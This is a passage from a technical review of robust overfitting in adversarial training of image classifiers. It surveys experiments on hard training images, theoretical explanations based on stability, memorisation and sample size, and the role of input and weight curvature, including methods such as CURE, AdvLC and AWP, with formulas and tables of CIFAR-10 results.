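| Current loss | No large-loss images from about epoch 100 | Yes |
| Current loss | No small-loss images from the start | None |

The first five rows suggest that the network overfits to hard images. The random selections show that the size of the training set doesn't explain the result.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that hard images also affect how robust the network is. Removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but reduced clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

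Other experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that a network learns little about robustness from the hardest images. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, but one trained without them classified 0% correctly. The selection explains part of this gap, because an image counts as hard if networks misclassify it for much of training. The stronger evidence is that robust test accuracy hardly changed when the researchers gave these 5,000 images random labels, but declined steadily when they did the same to the 5,000 easiest.

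Hard images are almost as useful as easy ones in ordinary training, but much less useful in adversarial training. A network trained normally on only the 10,000 hardest images reached a clean accuracy of 77.60%, compared with 78.46% for the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, the hardest images gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, which is worse than guessing, while the easiest gave 39.56%. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) similarly found that fitting atypical images in adversarial training improves only clean accuracy on other atypical images, and makes the network worse on typical ones.

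Even so, removing every difficult image would be a mistake. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy began to decline once they removed more than about the hardest 20% of images. Liu and colleagues also found that adding progressively harder images could improve a network, but only with early stopping.

The last two rows of the table seem to support the opposite conclusion, but much of the disagreement is about when the loss is measured. Yu and colleagues concluded that small-loss images cause robust overfitting, and contrasted this with the view of Dong, Xu and colleagues that hard images do. For example, one image might have a loss of 0.3 at epoch 90 and 0.1 at epoch 150, while another goes from 3.0 to 0.4. Both have a small loss by epoch 150, but the second is a hard image that the network has recently memorised.

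Yu and colleagues tested these two kinds of image separately. Images whose loss became small only after the learning rate cut at epoch 100 caused most of the overfitting, and those whose loss was already small contributed much less. The harmful small-loss images could therefore largely be the hard images that the other groups identified. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), the share of images with a loss below 0.5 grew to more than 40% after the first cut. A loss below 0.5 means that the network gives the correct class a probability above about 61%.

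Removing images by their current loss also differs from deleting a fixed set, because the training program skips an image whenever the network already fits it well enough for its loss to be below the threshold. This limits how closely the network can fit both easy and hard images, which would reduce memorisation of both.

In a further test, Yu and colleagues kept the small-loss images but scaled up their loss to a minimum of 1.5. Under 20-step PGD, a ResNet-18's drop from best to final robust accuracy shrank from 7.86 points to 0.03, and its best robust accuracy rose from 52.29% to 56.90%. But the network was much less robust than one from plain adversarial training, since its best accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.12%, compared with 47.99%. A second version, which raised the loss by perturbing the weights, reached 50.70% under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 50.32% at the end.

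Timing doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. Removing the least stably learned images stopped overfitting, but removing images with a large loss at epoch 100 didn't, even though those should mostly be hard images. Perhaps the loss at a single epoch doesn't measure difficulty well, or enough moderately hard images remained for the network to memorise. Researchers could test this by applying both rankings to the same network and removing equal numbers of images at the same epoch.

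## Can theory explain why robust accuracy falls while clean accuracy does not?

Experiments on hard images and imperfect labels show what a network memorises late in training, but not why memorising it should reduce robustness and leave clean accuracy intact. Theorists have tried to explain this by proving results about simple models, usually with two classes, artificial data and at most two layers. Most of these results explain why models are more robust on training data than on test data, but few explain why test robustness first rises and then falls.

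### The amount of data

One long-standing explanation, usually credited to Schmidt and colleagues (2018), is that robust learning needs more data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robust classifier can need significantly more labelled examples than an ordinary one, even in simple data models.

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, give conditions for one such model. The examples have d values each and form two noisy clusters, one per class, centred at μ and −μ. The length of μ is the signal strength, s. The attacker can add any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an adversarially trained two-layer network has a small clean error if the number of examples, n, is much larger than d/s⁴. For a small robust error, n must be much larger than d(1 + ε)²/s⁴. With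 ε = 1, the requirement for robustness is four times that for clean accuracy.

These conditions are sufficient, so they don't prove that a robust classifier needs the extra data. In simulations with 100 training examples and ε fixed at a tenth of s, however, robust accuracy held up only until d was on the order of s², while clean accuracy held up until d was on the order of s⁴.

A shortage of data can explain a robust generalisation gap, and it fits Rice and colleagues' finding that extra images were the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping. But the training set is the same size at epoch 200 as at epoch 100, so a shortage alone can't explain why robust accuracy falls late in training. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) suggest that changes in the perturbed images could help explain it. These images change as the network changes, and they found that the images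 become harder to generalise from as training goes on. Robust overfitting correlated with this growing difficulty, though that doesn't establish which causes which.

### Kinks in the adversarial loss

Another group of theories uses algorithmic stability to account for training time. Suppose a researcher trains a network twice, with the same random choices, on two datasets that differ in a single image. If the two runs end with almost the same weights, no single image has much influence, so the network can't do much better on its training images than on new ones.

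Ordinary training is stable when the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually as the weights change. Adversarial training uses the maximum loss within the attacker's budget, and taking this maximum can create kinks. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) illustrates this with one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the smooth loss log(1 + e^(θx)). If an attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.2, the worst input is 1.2 when θ is positive and 0.8 when θ is negative. As θ rises through zero, the slope of the worst-case loss therefore jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. This jump equals ε, so a larger budget makes a sharper kink.

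Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, proved that such kinks can make training unstable. They constructed a smooth clean loss for which the weights from the two runs drift apart in proportion to η√T, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of updates. Once training has run for at least n updates, more data doesn't reduce this part of the drift.

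Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, objected that the matching upper limit was the same for every budget, even though training with a tiny budget hardly overfits. They derived a limit that depends on ε. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and a small constant learning rate, it is

robust test loss − robust training loss ≤ 2L·L_z·ε·ηT + 2L²·ηT/n

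L limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, and L_z limits how fast the loss's gradient with respect to the weights can change with the input. The second term also applies to ordinary training and shrinks as the dataset grows. Adversarial training adds the first term, which stays the same size however large the dataset is.

On a smooth convex loss, an update with a small learning rate never pushes the two runs apart if both use the same image. They can separate only when training reaches the one image that differs, about once every n updates. If the loss has kinks, the two runs can sit on opposite sides of a kink and receive different gradients from the same image, so they can separate at any update.

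This theory comes close to predicting the observed learning curve. The error left over from unfinished training shrinks roughly as 1/(ηT), while the additional term grows with ηT. Their sum falls at first and then rises, so there is a best time to stop:

T* = D / (η·√(2L·L_z·ε + 2L²/n))

D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. With a larger budget, the best time to stop training comes earlier. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a constant learning rate of 0.01, robust test accuracy did fall faster with larger budgets.

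The theory explains the timing less well. The limit grows with the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so it grows most while the learning rate is high. Under the usual CIFAR-10 schedule, about 95% of the permitted gap accumulates before the first learning rate cut, yet robust accuracy starts to fall only after that cut. A real gap smaller than the upper limit doesn't contradict it, but the limit doesn't explain why the fall starts when it does.

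The argument also does not explain why clean accuracy does not fall. It limits the distance between two sets of weights, and that distance limits the gap for the clean loss as much as for the loss under attack. If unstable weights were the only cause, clean accuracy could fall too.

### Would a smooth activation remove the additional term?

A smooth activation function does not remove the additional term. The one-weight example above has no activation function, yet its loss still has a kink. Xing, Song and Cheng's lower limit holds even when the clean loss is smooth, and so does the one Xiao and colleagues derived.

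Zhang, Wang and Arora studied two-layer networks with smooth activations in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*. Even with a perfect attack, their upper bound on how far the two runs drift apart is of order η√T + ηT/n, and more data doesn't reduce the η√T term. Their theorem also requires a width that grows with (ηT)². Ignoring constants, 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1, with 128 images per update, would require about 15 million hidden units.

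A smoother activation might still make the term smaller. For a single unit with output σ(wx), the gradient with respect to the weight w is x·σ'(wx). The rate at which this gradient changes with the input is

σ'(wx) + wx·σ''(wx)

Activation curvature affects only the second part. At ReLU's kink, σ'' is unbounded, so L_z isn't finite and the theory doesn't strictly apply. With SiLU, both parts are finite on bounded data. Even a linear activation, which has no curvature, leaves the first part in place. Xiao and colleagues mention SiLU as a possible way to lower L_z, but only as a direction for future work.

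Removing the term requires a change to the training method. Xing, Song and Cheng add random noise to the weights and the images, which makes it unlikely that training lands on a kink. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, instead replace the problem of minimising the adversarial loss h(w) with

min_u min_w [ h(w) + (p/2)·‖w − u‖² ]

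The added penalty keeps the weights w close to a slowly moving anchor u. Training alternates between updating w for several steps and moving u part of the way towards w. The penalty doesn't change the best solution, but the loss as a function of u is smooth. For this method, the bound on the gap approaches zero as the amount of training data grows without limit.

In Xiao, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the method also reduced the fall in robust accuracy late in training. A gap between training and test accuracy remained, which they attribute to the limited number of images. The experiment supports the method more than the explanation, because the anchor smooths out kinks but is also a running average of earlier weights. They compare its role to that of weight averaging.

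Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, use a bound on the generalisation gap to attribute robust overfitting instead to PGD's sensitivity to small gradient changes. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a tiny change in a value near zero can reverse a whole step of the attack. However, Rice and colleagues also observed robust overfitting with ℓ2 budgets, where PGD normally rescales the gradient instead of taking signs. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because rescaling can also magnify tiny gradients.

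### Learning the signal and memorising the noise

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask how a network can classify clean test images and perturbed training images correctly but still fail on perturbed test images. They use "robust overfitting" to mean this gap between perturbed training and test images, not the fall in robust accuracy late in training.

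Li and Li's first answer is that a network that is robust only on its training images can be much smaller than one that is also robust on new images. It can be built from an ordinary classifier that is accurate but not robust, by assigning the correct label to every point within the perturbation budget of each training image. The resulting classifier is robust on the training set and unchanged almost everywhere else. Li and Li proved that a ReLU network can do this with roughly N·D extra parameters, where N is the number of training images and D is the number of values in each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the worst case, a network that is also robust on new images needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D.

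The worst case is one specially constructed data distribution, and there is no evidence that photographs resemble it. The proof also shows only that a memorising network exists, so Li and Li analysed how training might reach one. In their second model, each image consists of patches. One contains a signal of strength s, which points in opposite directions for the two classes, and the others contain only noise. The attacker can weaken the signal from s to s − ε, and a two-layer network learns from the weakened images.

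U measures how much of the signal the network has learned, and V_i measures how much of the noise in training image i it has memorised. The activation raises positive inputs to the power q. If we ignore the noise in test images, the scores for the correct class are as follows, using the invented values q = 3, s = 10, ε = 9, U = 0.005 and V_i = 5.

| Image | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test image | s^q · U | 5 |
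| Perturbed training image i | (s − ε)^q · U + V_i | 5.005 |
| Perturbed test image | (s − ε)^q · U | 0.005 |

Training goes through three phases. The network first learns part of the signal, enough to classify clean images. It then almost stops learning the signal, because the attack removes nearly all of it from the training images. Finally, the network can lower its loss only by memorising the noise in each image, and it does so until it fits the whole perturbed training set. Test images don't contain that noise, so a new image under attack has a score close to zero, and its own noise can easily push it into the wrong class. Li and Li proved that the robust test error is close to one half or higher, which is no better than guessing.

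This explains well why memorisation needn't harm clean accuracy, since the network keeps the signal it learned at the start. It explains a late fall in robustness less well. The network in the model never unlearns the signal, so although the theory predicts a wide gap, it gives no clear reason for robust test accuracy to peak and then decline.

The network in this proof memorises even though its activation is smooth, which is also a reason not to expect too much from smooth activations.

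In a simulation with 20 training examples, Li and Li measured 98.5% clean test accuracy, 100% robust training accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. But they set the attacker's perturbation budget equal to the signal strength. This lets the attacker erase the signal completely, so no classifier could have been reliably robust.

### When memorisation is harmless

Wang, Zhang and Arora reached the opposite conclusion. In their model of two noisy clusters, a two-layer network can fit every perturbed training example, including those with wrong labels, and still be close to the best possible robustness on new data. This is called benign overfitting. If a share ν of the labels is wrong, they proved that

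robust test error ≤ ν + 2·exp( −c·s²·( (s/C)·√(n/d) − ε/s )² )

where c and C are constants. Setting ε to zero gives the corresponding limit on clean error. The exponential part is small when the signal is strong and the budget is a small enough fraction of it.

The theorem covers both ReLU and certain smooth activations, so smoothness isn't what makes overfitting harmless. The theorem doesn't cover SiLU, because it requires the slope of a smooth activation to be always positive and at most 1. SiLU's slope is negative for some inputs and above 1 for others.

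The result differs from Li and Li's mainly because of the size of the attack budget relative to the signal. In Li and Li's model, the attack removes almost the whole signal. The bound on robust error in the formula above applies only if ε/s is at most (s/C)·√(n/d), and other assumptions keep that upper limit well below 1. Wang, Zhang and Arora also proved that once ε reaches s, every classifier has a robust error of at least one half. They see no conflict with the experiments on robust overfitting, because those experiments also found little or no overfitting at small budgets.

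A later proof by the same Li and Li, in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), supports this reading. In their setup, each class has a few strong features and many weak ones, and the perturbation budget is about the size of the weak ones. With ordinary training, the network mostly learns the weak features, which an attacker can replace with those of another class. Adversarial training suppresses the weak features and strengthens the strong ones, which makes the network more robust. The crucial assumption is again that some of the signal survives the attack.

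Benign overfitting also depends on having far more dimensions than examples. Wang, Zhang and Arora assume that the number of dimensions, d, is larger than a multiple of n², where n is the number of training examples. With that many dimensions, the noise in different examples is almost unrelated, so memorising one example has little effect on the others. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images, so n² is about 800,000 times d and the assumption fails. In Wang, Zhang and Arora's simulations, the robust test error settled at the 10% label noise rate, but these used 100 examples and perturbation budgets of 5% to 15% of the signal strength. They report similar trends on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where their assumptions about the data don't hold.

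### Very wide networks

Some theorists study networks so wide that their weights barely move from their random starting values. Such a network is almost linear in its weights, and a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes how it learns. Fu and Wang (2023) used this approximation to argue that very long adversarial training drives a wide network back towards the one that ordinary training would have produced. This would account for robust accuracy falling late in training while clean accuracy does not, a combination the other theories struggle to explain.

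Real networks, though, learn new features, so their weights move. Wang, Zhang and Arora point to a proof that the regime in which weights stay near their starting values conflicts with robustness. An analysis limited to that regime may therefore describe the fall in robust accuracy of a network that was never very robust.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness describes how large a network must be to fit noisy data without becoming steep. A function's Lipschitz constant, Λ, is its maximum steepness, so the output never changes by more than Λ times the change in the input. For a broad class of data, fitting n examples of dimension d with a bounded Λ requires at least about n·d parameters, roughly d times as many as fitting them without that bound. Bubeck and Sellke left open how this relates to robustness on new data.

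More and colleagues address that question for squared loss and ℓ2 perturbations. If v is the unavoidable noise in the labels and t is the clean training loss, they prove that

robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ v − (√t + Λε)²

as long as √t + Λε is smaller than √v. With v = 0.25, t = 0.04 and Λε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. If the function is steeper and Λε = 0.3, the guaranteed gap disappears. A flatter function can thus have a larger guaranteed gap, because it does better on perturbed training examples, which is another reason not to judge robustness by the gap. The gap in this formula also isn't specific to attacks. With ε = 0, it would be at least 0.21, simply because the function has fitted noise.

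More and colleagues then ask how steep a function must be to fit the noise. Earlier work had shown that, for arbitrary data, the steepness Λ must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). They find the same rate for the loss under attack when they consider all functions of a given steepness. When they consider only functions with a small loss, the limit also depends on the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the general rate barely constrains an image classifier. The theory also doesn't cover the order in which a network learns, so it can't explain a fall late in training.

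### Attacking the wrong loss

All the theories above assume that the attack's objective is correct. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues that this objective is the mistake. Training uses a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, because the classification error has no useful gradient. Lowering the surrogate makes sense in training, since a small enough loss guarantees a correct prediction. But the attack raises the surrogate, and raising it as far as possible need not produce an error.

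Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations of an image with three possible classes. Under the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. Under the second, it gives the correct class 0.45 and the others 0.50 and 0.05. The cross-entropy loss is −log of the correct class's probability, so it is 0.92 for the first perturbation and 0.80 for the second. An attacker who maximizes the loss would therefore choose the first, which the network still classifies correctly, and miss the second, which is the only adversarial example of the two.

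Robey's alternative gives the attack and the training different objectives, which makes adversarial training a non-zero-sum game. The attack, called BETA (best targeted attack), looks for the perturbation δ and the wrong class j that maximise

f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

where f_j is the score for class j and y is the correct class. If this difference is positive, the prediction is wrong. Training then lowers the usual surrogate loss at the perturbation that BETA found. Robey reports that networks trained this way don't suffer from robust overfitting.

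That result would show that the choice of attack matters in practice, but not that the surrogate loss is the general cause of overfitting. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss rises exactly when the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's, so both objectives select the same perturbation. Li and Li's patch model has two classes and a perfect attack within its permitted set, yet its network still memorises the training set without becoming robust on new data.

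## Is robust overfitting a matter of sharp loss curvature?

In the stability theories, robust overfitting comes from gradients that change too abruptly. Curvature measures how fast gradients change, so researchers have asked whether training causes robust overfitting by moving the network into a sharply curved part of the loss. The loss depends on both the image and the weights, so it has two curvatures, which papers often conflate. Input curvature measures how fast the gradient changes with the image. Weight curvature, or sharpness, measures how fast it changes with the weights, and a network with low sharpness is called flat.

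The loss's curvature with respect to the input can differ greatly from its curvature with respect to the weights. Take a model with one weight w, one input x and the loss ℓ(wx). The second derivative is w²·ℓ'' with respect to the input and x²·ℓ'' with respect to the weight. With w = 10 and x = 0.1, the input curvature is 10,000 times the weight curvature. Swapping the two values reverses the ratio but leaves the loss unchanged, because wx is still 1. In a deep network, a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian describes each curvature, and its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

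### Input curvature and the smallest successful attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how input curvature limits robustness. Suppose a network classifies an image x correctly with a loss of ℓ(x), and the prediction becomes wrong when the loss reaches t. The margin is c = t − ℓ(x). Let g be the gradient with respect to the image, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian and u the direction of that eigenvalue. If a quadratic function describes the loss well near x, the smallest perturbation r* that causes an error satisfies

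(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. The lower limit holds because a perturbation of length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α + να²/2, which must reach c to cause an error. The upper limit is the distance an attacker needs when moving along u. If the gradient itself points along u, the two limits are equal and the formula is exact.

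The table gives the result for that case with a gradient norm of 1 and a margin of 1.

| Input curvature ν | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fooling perturbation | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The smallest perturbation depends on the slope as well as the curvature. At ν = 2, doubling the gradient norm shrinks the smallest perturbation from 0.62 to 0.41. In real networks, the gradient points roughly in the most curved direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples. Perfect alignment is 1, and two random directions would give about 0.02.

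The further training also greatly reduced input curvature. To find out whether this was what made the network robust, they replaced the adversarial examples with a direct penalty on curvature, called CURE:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is a direction in which the loss tends to curve sharply, and h is a small distance. The penalty is large if the gradient changes much over that distance. After 20 epochs of training with the penalty, a ResNet-18 that had started with no robustness reached a robust accuracy of 36.3% under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A Wide ResNet reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. An attack that doesn't use gradients did no better than PGD against the Wide ResNet, so the penalty had not merely made the gradients less useful for attacks.

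This is good evidence that reducing input curvature makes a network more robust. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports a similar association. Its new training loss improved robustness and also made the loss around each image much flatter. Neither result shows that input curvature causes robustness to fall late in training.

### Input curvature as overfitting sets in

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, tracked the input gradient and the 20 largest eigenvalues of the input Hessian over 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. Input curvature increased during adversarial training, even without catastrophic overfitting. After the first learning rate cut, the size of the input gradient on training images diverged from its size on validation images.

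One hypothesis is that curvature and weak attacks reinforce each other. Adversarial training makes a network robust by suppressing the gradients that the attack exploits. On a more curved loss surface, a ten-step attack finds less effective perturbations, so training suppresses those gradients less and the curvature can grow further.

Li and Spratling tested both halves of this loop. They trained a robust network for one more epoch on adversarial examples weakened by shrinking the perturbations or reversing some of their signs. Weaker examples led to higher curvature. They also compared one-step and ten-step attacks with a 50-step attack on networks of varying curvature. Both shorter attacks became less effective as curvature rose, especially the one-step attack.

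The loop explains why training might become less effective, but not why the network behaves differently on new images. Li and Spratling attribute that difference to the loss on clean images, which adversarial training also reduces. When they subtracted part of the clean loss from the training objective, the gap between training and test loss under attack shrank. But this experiment used one-step training and measured the gap, not the best-to-final drop. Li and Spratling say they can't explain why reducing the clean loss makes the gradients diverge.

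Their remedy, AdvLC, penalises differences between the network's scores for a clean image and for its perturbed version, counting only the largest tenth in each batch. Because it reuses the adversarial examples from training, it adds only about 3% to the training time. The table compares AdvLC with other methods on a ResNet-18 and gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent. GradAlign penalises changes in the gradient's direction, and self-distillation trains the network partly on the predictions of two earlier networks. The curvature figure combines the 20 largest eigenvalues on test images at the end of training.

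| Method, added to PGD training | Best | End | Drop | Input curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.50 | 40.42 | 6.1 | 0.117 |
| GradAlign | 45.01 | 38.96 | 6.1 | 0.063 |
| CURE | 46.24 | 42.38 | 3.9 | 0.020 |
| AdvLC | 48.73 | 45.11 | 3.6 | 0.033 |
| Self-distillation | 47.92 | 46.15 | 1.8 | 0.050 |

AdvLC improved robustness at both checkpoints and reduced the drop between them, but it lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint by about two points. The other results in the table do not fit well with the idea that input curvature determines how much a network overfits. GradAlign almost halved the curvature without changing the drop. CURE produced the lowest curvature of the five, yet its drop was more than twice that of self-distillation. All the networks use ReLU, and the Hessian does not capture its kinks. Li and Spratling checked whether this mattered by replacing ReLU with a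 smooth approximation, and the curvature followed the same trend during training.

### Why flat weights might generalise

The usual argument for flatness is that the training loss and the test loss are slightly different functions of the weights, and the mismatch between their minima raises the test loss more when the curvature is high. Suppose the loss is k/2 times the squared distance from its minimum, where k is the curvature, and the minimum for test images lies 0.1 away from the one that training finds. The mismatch then adds 0.01 to the test loss if k is 2, and 1 if k is 200.

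PAC-Bayes bounds make a related argument precise by limiting the average test error of many randomly perturbed copies of a network. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that the copies of a flat network can vary widely without raising the training loss, which tightens the bound. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) applies the argument to adversarial training. Its bound on the robust generalisation gap depends on how much random changes to the weights raise the loss under attack, on average. Like the stability bounds, it limits the gap but does not predict when test robustness will fall.

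Wu and colleagues also plotted the loss under attack as they moved a network's weights in random directions. Earlier attempts to link the shape of this loss surface to robustness had failed because they reused adversarial examples made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss once the weights have moved. Wu and colleagues ran a new attack at every point. Their ResNet-18 was most robust at epoch 103. The loss surface was very flat before then, and afterwards it became sharper as the generalisation gap widened.

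### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues then designed a training method that seeks flat weights directly. Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, looks for weights w that keep the loss under attack, ρ, low even after the worst small change v to the weights:

min_w max_v ρ(w + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

The limit γ is relative to the size of each layer's weights. For each batch of images, training works like this:

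1. Attack the images with ten-step PGD, using the current weights.
2. Take one gradient step that changes the weights so as to raise the average loss on those perturbed images. Cut the change back wherever it exceeds γ.
3. Compute the training gradient at the changed weights and use it for an ordinary update.
4. Subtract the change v, which leaves the original weights plus the update.

The weight change has to raise the loss on the whole batch, whereas PGD chooses a separate perturbation for each image. The extra computation lengthens training by about 8%.

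The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for a ResNet-18, in per cent.

| Dataset and norm | Plain, best | Plain, end | Drop | AWP, best | AWP, end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79 | 44.44 | 8.4 | 55.39 | 54.73 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22 | 20.82 | 6.4 | 30.71 | 30.28 | 0.4 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36 | 44.49 | 8.9 | 59.12 | 55.87 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15 | 65.93 | 3.2 | 72.69 | 72.08 | 0.6 |
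| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33 | 35.27 | 6.1 | 45.60 | 44.66 | 0.9 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87 | 65.03 | 1.8 | 72.57 | 67.73 | 4.8 |

AWP made the network more robust at both the best and final checkpoints in all six settings, so it helps even with early stopping. It also shrank the drop between the two checkpoints in five settings. On SVHN with the ℓ2 budget, the drop grew from 1.8 points to 4.8 because the best checkpoint improved more than the final one.

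The gains also held against AutoAttack. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 52.60% to 54.04% for plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. Clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point with plain adversarial training and rose slightly with TRADES.

A flatter loss does not always improve robustness, however. As Wu and colleagues increased γ, the loss became flatter and the generalisation gap narrowed, but at γ = 0.02 robust accuracy had fallen on both training and test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise argues that worst-case weight changes undermine robustness gains unless a suitable criterion limits them.

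Two methods can make the loss similarly flat but produce very different robustness. Wu and colleagues trained networks with random weight changes, which had to be about as large as the weights themselves to make the loss about as flat as AWP did with γ = 0.005. These networks could no longer fit the training images well, so they were less robust on test images than networks from plain training.

### Flatness across many training methods

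Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured it across many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in loss under attack when each layer's weights move in a random direction by up to half their size. Their worst-case measure is the rise under the most harmful change a search finds, with changes limited to 0.075% of the weights' size. Both use new attacks on the changed network, and a higher value means a sharper loss surface.

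In Stutz and colleagues' baseline, both values rose with the test loss once robust overfitting began. Across all the networks, the average-case measure had a correlation of 0.85 with test loss under attack. The correlation was only 0.54 for the worst-case measure, which is closer to what AWP minimises, but they caution that this measure is harder to compare across methods.

The table shows some of their results, with robust error in per cent. Entropy-SGD is a training method that favours flat regions of the loss.

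| Method | Training error, end | Test error, end | Test error, early stopping | Average sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with ReLU | 10.7 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Baseline with SiLU | 5.6 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| TRADES | 15.8 | 56.7 | 53.4 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 46.1 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| AWP | 43.1 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
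| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Flatter networks generally had lower final test errors, with some large exceptions. Entropy-SGD gave the lowest average sharpness, but its test error was almost ten points higher than that of training with extra images. Replacing ReLU with SiLU made the network sharper by the average measure but flatter by the worst-case measure.

Flatness is much less closely related to the best robustness a method can reach. Stutz and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups by final robust error. From the most to the least robust group, average sharpness was 0.40, 0.69 and 1.21, and final error was 54.3%, 58.7% and 61.0%. With early stopping, the errors were 53.6%, 56.0% and 54.4%, so the sharpest group did better than the middle one. Sharpness at the end of training therefore mostly separated methods that had overfitted from those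 that hadn't.

The 0.85 correlation also concerns the loss rather than the error, and a network can lower its loss by making the same mistakes with less confidence. Label smoothing, which trains with less certain labels, reduced the baseline's average sharpness from 1.21 to 0.65, but its final robust error only from 62.8% to 61.2%. Part of the correlation may come from how sharpness is measured, since a network with very large output scores tends to have both a high loss on its mistakes and a loss that changes quickly when its weights change.

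### Sharpness can change when the network doesn't

Many papers measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, but rescaling the weights can change this eigenvalue without changing the network's outputs. For example, suppose a two-weight network outputs b·ReLU(a·x), and its loss at x = 1 is half the squared difference between the output and 1. With a = b = 1, the loss is zero and the largest eigenvalue is 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the network's output is the same as before for every x, but the largest eigenvalue is about 100.

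The same thing happens in full-sized networks. Stutz and colleagues rescaled their baseline without affecting its robustness, and its largest Hessian eigenvalue changed from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled one way and to 7,936 when they scaled the other. They found no correlation between this eigenvalue and robustness. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) avoids the Hessian partly for this reason and partly because Hessian measurements usually keep the adversarial examples fixed.

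Measuring weight changes relative to the size of the weights, as Wu and Stutz and their colleagues did, solves this problem, but other changes to the weights can still distort a flatness measure. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a popular estimate of flatness based on the last layer. Adding the same numbers to the weights of every class shifts all the scores equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but it can make the estimate arbitrarily large. Even setting one class's weights to zero, a common convention, doubles the estimate on average compared with centring the weights around zero. Centring the weights before measuring removes the ambiguity.

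A 2026 study by Walter and colleagues had used the same estimate to guarantee that no perturbation within a certain radius could raise the loss beyond a set amount. Opazo constructed a case with three training examples in which the loss rose by more than 210 times what the formula allowed. The formula includes curvature but not slope. At a minimum of the training loss, the slopes for individual examples average to zero, but each can still be steep. When the last layer's features in trained CIFAR-10 networks changed by 0.1%, the missing slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. Low curvature therefore can't guarantee robustness if the slope is steep, as is also true of the bound for input perturbations.

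### Does flatness prevent overfitting?

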